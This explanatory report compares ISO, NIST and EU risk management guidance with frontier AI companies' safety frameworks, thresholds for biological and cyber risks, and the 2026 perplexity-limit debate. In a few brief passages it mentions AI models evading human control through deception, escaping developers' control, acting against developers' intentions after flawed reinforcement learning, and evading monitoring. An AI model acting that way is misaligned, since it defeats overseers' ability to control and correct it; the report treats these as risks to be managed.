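# Risk management standards for foundation model developers, compared with the companies' own safety frameworks

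## What risk management standards and company safety frameworks are

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, from summarising contracts to writing software. European law calls it a general-purpose AI model. The most capable foundation models at a given time are called frontier AI. They cause concern because they may be able to do things that severely threaten public safety, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon.

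Standards bodies, governments and researchers have produced standards, guidelines and codes for how developers should manage the risks of foundation models. Many of these documents build on long practice in fields such as aviation and medical devices. Since 2023, the companies have also published their own policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs extra protection and when the company will withhold it.

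Risk management standards and company safety frameworks have developed largely separately. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. They found that the company frameworks were concrete and quick to change, but often didn't define risk or explain the limits they set. The standards had a mature vocabulary and an orderly procedure, but were abstract, slow to change and not designed for frontier AI. Some of the 23 researchers work at standards organisations, which may make them more favourable to standards than an AI company would be, but they criticise both.

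### Who writes the documents, and who must follow them

A consensus standard comes from a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Experts from many countries negotiate the text, and the body approves it. ISO reviews each standard every five years, and IEC every three to twelve. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it.

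A single agency writes a government guideline, usually by publishing a draft, collecting comments and then deciding what to keep. The main American example is a draft on the misuse of foundation models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. Following it is voluntary, and developers can meet its objectives in whatever way they consider appropriate and proportionate.

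The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhere between a guideline and a law. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the European Commission, and companies, academics and civil society groups commented on each draft. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign take on the code's commitments and can use them to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties also apply to companies that have not signed.

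Researchers also write proposals in the form of a standard. These bind nobody, though standards bodies and companies can borrow from them.

A company safety framework is a policy that the developer writes, approves and revises. These frameworks were voluntary until recently, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Most of the contrast that Ziosi and colleagues describe follows from who can change each document. Changing an ISO standard takes agreement among national bodies that may have little in common, so a limit in a standard is hard to loosen and also hard to update. A company can rewrite its framework as soon as its managers agree, which suits a technology that changes every few months but also lets the company change the limits it is supposed to follow.

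### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, a risk management standard for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which instructs the writers of safety standards, both define it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm.

ISO 31000 defines risk in relation to the organisation's own objectives. If a developer wants to launch a model in March, the possibility that testing will overrun is a risk in this sense. The effect on an objective can also be positive, since an uncertain event may turn out better than planned. The possibility that someone will use the model to poison a water supply is a risk only if it affects one of the developer's objectives, such as avoiding lawsuits or, if the developer has adopted it as a goal, protecting the public. Under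 the definition in Guide 51, harm to the people poisoned counts whatever the developer's objectives are.

ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, directs organisations to consider both positive and negative consequences when they decide how to judge risks. A company can then weigh a model's benefits against its harms on a single scale. The safety definition of risk doesn't include benefits, so whether a benefit justifies a risk is a separate decision, and people outside the company can see that someone made it.

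The safety definition fits catastrophic misuse better, because the people who suffer are hardly ever the people who set the objectives. However, a company can still make "no deaths" an objective under ISO 31000, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that, under the standards, organisations are expected to weigh consequences for outsiders as well as for themselves. The safety definition also has problems. It needs a probability, and there is no long record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to calculate one. And Guide 51 limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, which excludes election manipulation.

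Company frameworks mostly don't specify which definition they use. OpenAI's and Microsoft's both refer to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the tools people already have. This way of counting risk can go with either definition, but it makes the result depend on the baseline.

### The ISO 31000 process

ISO 31000 describes a standing system and a process for managing risk. Through the system, an organisation sets its risk policy, assigns responsibility, and allocates resources. People then apply the process to particular risks. Most later documents on AI follow the steps of this process in the same or a similar order.

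For example, the operator of a public swimming pool might disinfect the water with strong bleach and lower its pH with acid. If the two chemicals mix, they give off chlorine gas.

The operator begins with scope, context and criteria. It decides to assess the storage and delivery of chemicals, leaving drowning and slippery tiles for a later assessment. It notes that children use the hall and that the ventilation intake is next to the chemical store. It also sets its risk criteria, which it will use to judge how serious a risk is and whether to accept it. Suppose it will accept an event that could put swimmers in hospital no more than once in 1,000 years of operation. It helps to choose this figure now, because once the staff know how safe the pool is, they will be tempted to pick a limit that the pool already meets.

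Risk identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. For example, staff at a site that stores acid and bleach might follow a delivery from the lorry to the tanks and discover that the acid hose fits the inlet of the bleach tank.

Risk analysis establishes the nature and size of a risk. The pool takes 50 deliveries a year. The supplier's records suggest that drivers connect the wrong hose once in 5,000 deliveries, even with warning labels on the inlets. At that rate, the pool would have 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01 wrong connections a year, or one every 100 years. The gas would reach the hall through the ventilation, and dozens of people could need hospital treatment.

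In risk evaluation, the operator compares this result with its criteria. The estimated frequency of once in 100 years is ten times the limit of once in 1,000 years, so the risk is not acceptable as it stands. In other cases, ISO 31000 allows the operator to do nothing further, keep the existing controls, or analyse the risk further.

Risk treatment means changing the risk. The operator could remove the source of the risk by switching to a disinfectant that needs no acid, make the accident less likely with couplings that do not fit the wrong tank, or limit the damage with a gas alarm that shuts the ventilation. The operator chooses the couplings and estimates that they will prevent 19 out of 20 wrong connections. The residual risk, the part that remains after treatment, is one event in 2,000 years. Guide 51 calls for an evaluation both before and after treatment, and the pool meets its limit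 in the second evaluation.

The next step is monitoring and review, in which staff inspect the couplings and log near misses. If the pool changes supplier and the new drivers carry adaptors that fit every tank, the estimate no longer holds and the operator must return to the analysis. At every stage, the operator should also keep records and consult people who know the work, such as the drivers, who could have told it about the adaptors at the start.

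A foundation model developer finds nearly every step harder. It has no records of 5,000 comparable deliveries and does not know what its customers will build. How a developer should set scope and context for a model with no single purpose is an open question, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

The word "evaluation" regularly causes confusion because it is used for two different steps. Risk evaluation compares the estimated risk with the criteria, such as an estimate of once a century against a limit of once a millennium. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example with a set of questions on virology. It belongs to risk analysis, as does trying the acid hose on the bleach inlet in the pool example. A developer that has finished its model evaluations has gathered evidence but still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Company frameworks tend to blur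 the two steps because they usually express the decision as a comparison between a measured capability and a threshold.

### The main standards and guidelines

ISO published ISO 31000 in 2009 and revised it in 2018. It gives guidance to organizations of any kind and contains no requirements that an auditor could certify them against. ISO/IEC 23894, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as guidance on risk management for AI, followed in 2023. It keeps the ISO 31000 process and adds considerations particular to AI, such as collecting public information about comparable systems on the market.

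ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, instead sets requirements for a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs its AI work as a whole. Risk management is only one part of that system. An auditor can certify a company against the standard, and a certificate shows that the company has procedures and follows them, but not that a given model is safe enough to release.

In the United States, the general text is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released as voluntary guidance on 26 January 2023, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of American, European and ISO documents. Its four functions correspond roughly to parts of ISO 31000: Govern to the standing system, Map to context and identification, Measure to analysis, and Manage to decisions and treatment. The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, security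 and privacy.

The framework's Generative AI Profile followed on 26 July 2024. It identifies twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the four functions. President Trump's administration rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but the framework remains voluntary guidance, and NIST is now revising it. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework after an update on 30 September 2026.

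The Berkeley Profile, in full the "AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models", is a proposal by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley. The first version appeared in November 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. It keeps the four functions of the NIST framework and adds guidance under each for developers of large models. The Profile can be more specific than the NIST framework, which was written for any organisation that builds or uses AI, because its audience is much smaller.

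The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the AI Act classifies as having systemic risk. Of all these documents, the Code comes closest to combining risk management standards with the companies' own frameworks. Signatories must write a safety and security framework, much as the frontier companies had already done. They must also identify risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable, in a sequence similar to that of ISO 31000. The Code's risk tiers are based on model capabilities, an approach taken from the company frameworks.

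### NIST AI 800-1 and the institute that wrote it

NIST AI 800-1, "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models", is addressed directly to foundation model developers. NIST released the first draft on the same day as the Generative AI Profile and accepted comments until 9 September 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). More than 70 experts responded.

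The second draft followed on 15 January 2025. According to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse. The draft also put more weight on marginal risk and included more material for developers of open models and for other companies in the supply chain.

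NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) takes its definition of "dual-use" from Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The guidelines are narrower than the definition because they deal only with deliberate misuse by people. They exclude accidental harm, such as a model escaping its developer's control without anyone intending it. They include harms that are already common, such as sexual images of real people made without consent.

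The draft has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan how to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of deploying the model.
5. Mitigate that risk before deployment.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and no final version, withdrawal or replacement appears to have followed, so as of December 2026 it is safest to describe it as an unfinished draft. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, added a note in March 2026 that the draft was still active as of August 2025, but this evidence is thin and already old. Within a week of the draft's publication, the new administration rescinded Executive Order 14110, one of the authorities it cites. The draft also cites a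 statute and a national security memorandum, so the rescission did not by itself end the project.

The institute's later publications mostly concern measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on automated tests, with comments open until 31 March 2026. Another publication is a report on statistical methods for analysing test results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presented a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much better or faster people perform a task with a model than without it. That draft came out on 24 November 2026 and is open for comment until 22 February. These texts could meet much of the fourth objective, but judging by their subjects, none covers the whole process from identifying a risk to disclosing how the company handled it.

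The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence" and reflects the institute's latest name change. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in November 2023, and both drafts of AI 800-1 appeared under its name. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In his statement, as reported by MeriTalk, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

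On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the idea to the president's dislike of the word "artificial", so the term does not indicate how capable a system is in these documents. By 24 November the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its tasks now also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

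### How company frameworks arose

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a company framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

In all three policies, the company names a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes a capability threshold for each, which is the level of ability at which a model would become dangerous without further protection. The company tests its models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company promises to have specified safeguards in place before releasing it, and in some cases before continuing development. Unlike ISO 31000, which starts with an open search for whatever might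 go wrong, these policies start with a short list of dangers that the company has already chosen.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would keep its models below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Their thresholds are defined by risk, while those in the companies' policies are mostly defined by capability, which is only one factor in risk.

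According to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a policy by December 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments. The other eight signatories had no policy on METR's list ten months after the deadline. The table gives the title and version of each policy as of December 2025, and whether METR found three of the survey's main elements in it.

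| Company | Framework in December 2025 | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, v2.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
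| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | No | No | No |

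Only half of the twelve have all three elements. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malware and unlawful discrimination, so its policy has little in common with Anthropic's except that both are safety frameworks. A count of companies "with a framework" is therefore a better guide to how widely companies have taken up the Seoul promise to publish than to how many have bound themselves to stop.

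Companies have continued to make joint pledges. At the end of September 2026, leading technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at President Trump's invitation, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google among the executives who met the president.

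## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The pool operator in the earlier example chose its limit, one serious event in 1,000 years, before anyone inspected the hoses. Under ISO 31000, every organisation should set its limit early. Foundation model developers also set limits in advance, but most of these concern what a model can do rather than how often people may be harmed.

### What risk criteria have to settle

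When setting its risk criteria, an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 23894 should define consequences and likelihood, and decide how to measure them and combine them into a level of risk. It should also decide how to keep the measurements consistent and how to account for risks that occur together or in sequence. The standard leaves these choices to the organisation.

The unit a developer uses to measure consequences can change whether it judges a model's risk acceptable. A developer that counts deaths will worry more about a biological attack than about a week-long failure of a payment network, while one that counts dollars may do the opposite. Likelihood also needs a unit, because a tiny risk per conversation can be a large one per day. If each conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm, a service that handles a billion conversations a day should expect one such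 harm daily.

A company can compare its risks reliably only if its teams rate them on the same scale. If its biologists call a risk "high" at a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and its security engineers use the word for a 1 in 10 chance, managers who treat the two alike will put their effort in the wrong place. The company's total risk also matters, because if ten independent events each have a 1% chance of happening in a year, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%. A company could therefore accept every risk on its list and still face a total risk that it would consider unacceptable.

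The US Federal Aviation Administration defines a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, and limits such failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents this criterion as a model for AI. At one failure per billion hours, a single aircraft flying continuously would have a catastrophic failure about every 114,000 years on average. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would log 87.6 million hours a year and have one about every 11 years.

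The aviation criterion defines the consequence, sets a number for its likelihood and uses a unit that airlines already record. Someone still has to decide whether the number applies to each system or to the whole aircraft. If an aircraft had 100 systems that could each bring it down, and each just met the limit, the aircraft as a whole would fail once every ten million hours, which is a hundred times the limit.

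In aviation, a regulator sets the limit on acceptable risk, and manufacturers have to meet it. They can do so because they have decades of flight records and can test a part until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable record, and no regulator has set a numerical limit for them.

### Three companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are easiest to compare on biological and chemical weapons, because all three set capability thresholds for them. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. The table paraphrases the thresholds in force in December 2025, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* recorded them.

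| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them | The model can substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state that has its own experts | None |
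| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework Version 2 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention | For "High", the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | None | A world without generative AI |

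The three lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, an amateur who becomes capable of a serious attack, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, so its baseline stays fixed as other companies release stronger models. If a developer instead compared its model with whatever was on the market, each release would look like a small addition to the last, and many small additions could accumulate without any model reaching a threshold.

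None of the thresholds gives a number for likelihood. The decision depends on words such as "significantly", "substantially" and "meaningful". OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but its thresholds do not state how probable that harm becomes once a model reaches them. Google DeepMind's reference to expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, comes closest to a risk criterion, but its threshold gives no figure for either.

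Suppose a model raises an amateur group's chance of a successful attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If ten groups try each year, the model adds 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009 attacks a year, or about one a century. If 1,000 groups try, it adds 0.9 attacks a year. The model's capability is the same in both cases and would fall on the same side of every threshold in the table, but the added risk is a hundred times greater when 1,000 groups try.

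Ziosi and colleagues also could not tell whether the same tier represented the same level of risk for weapons as for automated AI research. Anthropic was among the most explicit about where its levels came from. It modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. But biosafety levels set out increasingly strict precautions, and a laboratory can follow them without deciding how many accidents it would accept.

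Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach certain capability thresholds make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

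That recommendation is closer to a risk criterion than the thresholds in the table because it directly addresses likelihood. But it does not quantify "significantly", and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's unconditional promise is about precautions. It will keep at least the protections of its third safety level when a model reaches the thresholds.

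### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can measure capabilities. A company can test whether its model answers virologists' questions or breaks into a practice network, but it can't observe how often AI-assisted pandemics occur, because none has happened. A made-up percentage could give managers false confidence. Microsoft's framework similarly defends qualitative thresholds because they leave room for flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still at an early stage. Measuring capabilities also gives an earlier warning than counting incidents.

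A model's capabilities only partly determine how much harm it causes. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what safeguards surround it, and how well the people they attack can defend themselves. A limit on risk takes all of these into account. It also puts different dangers on one scale, so a company can see whether it is being stricter about hacking than about poison gas.

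Campos and colleagues add that a developer without a stated limit can let risk climb unnoticed. As each new model becomes somewhat more dangerous, even the company's best safeguards gradually fall behind, and nobody has a fixed figure to measure the change against. Campos and colleagues also point out that developers already accept some level of risk through their choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot argue with that level because developers don't state it.

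A developer that wants to launch can bias a numerical estimate by choosing favorable assumptions, but it can stretch a word like "meaningful" at least as easily. Critics can check the estimate's assumptions once they are written down.

Risk thresholds and capability thresholds can also be used together. A developer, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Experts then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that level with given safeguards, and the developer's staff test for those capabilities. This keeps the practical advantage of capability thresholds and bases them on an explicit level of acceptable risk.

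### From a risk tolerance to paired indicators

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, turn this idea into a procedure. It starts with a risk tolerance, the total level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They prefer to express it as a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, a described scenario can replace the number. They give the example of a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would be generous, because a 10% chance each year amounts to about a 65% chance of at least one such event in ten years.

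They think regulators should set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation. Until then, developers should set and document their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

The developer then treats the tolerance as a budget and divides it among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that concentrates on coding might allot a larger share to cyberattack risk and a smaller one to biological risk. This accounts for combined risks, since the shares can't add up to more than the total, but it also lets commercial strategy influence which dangers the public bears.

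A risk model comes next. It is a step-by-step scenario of how the AI model could lead to harm, with an estimate for each step. For example, experts might judge which hacking tasks an AI model would have to be able to do to raise a criminal gang's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then form a test whose score can be related to real-world risk. How developers get from test scores to such estimates is part of risk analysis, which is covered later.

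From the risk model, the developer derives two kinds of indicator:

- A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger. Usually it is a capability, such as a score on a hacking test, but it can also be something outside the company, such as growing use of language models by criminals.
- A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well safeguards work. It might be the difficulty of stealing the model, or the number of times a month that users get round its restrictions.

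Each risk indicator has a threshold, and when it is reached, the paired control indicator must reach its own threshold. The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks. In practice the safeguards are often fixed, so a developer can stay within its tolerance only by limiting the model's capabilities.

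Their example, which they label fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The following invented figures show how a developer could derive such a rule.

Suppose that criminals can cause this much damage only by stealing the model and attacking with it, and that the developer's current security leaves a 30% chance of theft each year. With a model that scores below 60%, the thieves would have a 2% chance of success, so the annual risk is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.6%, which is within the 1% tolerance. With a model that scores 60%, experts put the thieves' chance of success at 20%, which raises the risk to 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. To meet the tolerance, the developer must cut the chance of theft to 0.01 ÷ 0.20 =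 5%. If security level 3 would cut it to 4%, the risk falls to 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.8%, and the developer can write the rule that a model scoring 60% requires security level 3.

This calculation depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If the thieves' real chance of success were 40%, the risk would be 1.6% a year, and the developer would exceed its tolerance while both indicators looked satisfactory. Campos and colleagues concede that such numerical links between capabilities and risks are still difficult to establish. Their procedure makes a guess visible and open to correction, which is better than a threshold with no stated reason, but AI still has nothing like the evidence behind the aviation limit. The comparison by Ziosi and colleagues isn't independent support for the procedure, since Siméon Campos is an author of both works.

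### The Berkeley Profile and the EU Code

The Berkeley Profile includes setting risk tolerances among its high-priority steps. It recommends that developers set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks, including a substantial chance of a catastrophe for which they lack adequate safeguards. This draws on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, under which an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage them. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, and the Profile's term "substantial" leaves about as much room for judgement as the adjectives in the companies' own frameworks.

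The EU Code of Practice is more specific about the form a limit should take. Signatories commit to specifying in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, usually by dividing it into tiers. In the text that *Common Elements* reproduces, these tiers are based on capabilities, and signatories may add estimates of risk to them. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. A company whose model has reached its highest tier must therefore define a higher one.

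Signatories must also explain why their tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, at an acceptable level. They must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests, safeguards that may fail, and improvements to the model after testing. Because signatories have to give reasons and consider risks in combination, the Code is closer to ISO/IEC 23894 than most company frameworks are. But it sets no numerical limit comparable to one failure per billion flight hours. Each company still proposes its own limit, so two signatories can justify different ones.

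### A shared limit measured by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that all leading developers would share, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for them on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform common safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2.

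OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score less than 0.8. Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures must be on the loss scale.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They argue that the rules must apply to every developer because otherwise a cautious company would fall behind. Constantin (2026)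 noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for the first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty for violations.

In Campos and colleagues' terms, perplexity would be the key risk indicator and the ability to monitor models the key control indicator. The proposal lacks a risk tolerance to connect them. A threshold for biological weapons is at least tied to a specific harm, whereas a perplexity score is compatible with many different dangers.

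Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, when it later learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

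OpenAI's data support this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit would be more restrictive now than it would have been then.

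In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a constant perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, and companies under a cap would have more reason to improve everything other than perplexity.

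The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game the measure. They give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it is at least a concrete measurement.

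The third drawback is that companies would respond to a cap on pretraining by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also takes from Kaplan's reply the point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, to use when the limit rises.

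Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies' scores. The proposal was for perplexity "and other measurements", so the dispute is partly about which measurements to add. Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also think perplexity could be one of a wider set of limits. They judge that a cap on perplexity alone would be worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

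## Identifying risks

ISO 31000 and the AI standards based on it describe how an organisation should search for risks, but don't list the risks themselves. The organisation considers where harm could begin, what events could follow, whom they would affect, and how reliable its information is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) recommends that staff record in a register the risks they find, their assumptions and methods, and any later changes. An auditor can then see where the staff looked as well as what they found.

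Company frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of risks rather than an open search. In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google concentrated on risks they had already chosen. OpenAI and Microsoft called their assessments "holistic" without clearly explaining the term. Meta came closer to an open search, since it planned workshops with outside experts and used threat scenarios to look for emerging risks. The frameworks rarely mentioned gaps in the company's knowledge, which ISO 31000 treats as part of identification.

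A short list of dangers has practical advantages. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes specialists who are hard to find, and a company that tested for fifty dangers at once might test for all of them badly. Outsiders can also check whether a company tested for three named dangers more easily than whether it searched well for dangers. But a list tends to preserve its gaps, because the company runs no tests for a missing danger and so gathers no evidence for adding it.

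### Proxy models and threat profiles

NIST AI 800-1 recommends that developers start before training a model, by forecasting its capabilities from "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities (Practice 1.1). A company planning a new chat model would pick a comparable one that many people use and researchers have studied. It would find out how often people misuse that model, how much the model helps them, and how well its safeguards work. It should also consider less similar models. If criminals already get useful help from a much weaker model, the company should prioritize testing the new one for the same misuse.

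The more the new model differs from its proxies, the less reliable the forecast. NIST therefore recommends that developers estimate their uncertainty and consider letting experts experiment with unfinished versions of the model. If the model might need stronger safeguards, the developer should consider testing it more often during development and preparing more safeguards. A developer's view of a model can change within days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before, largely from that week's tests, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model.

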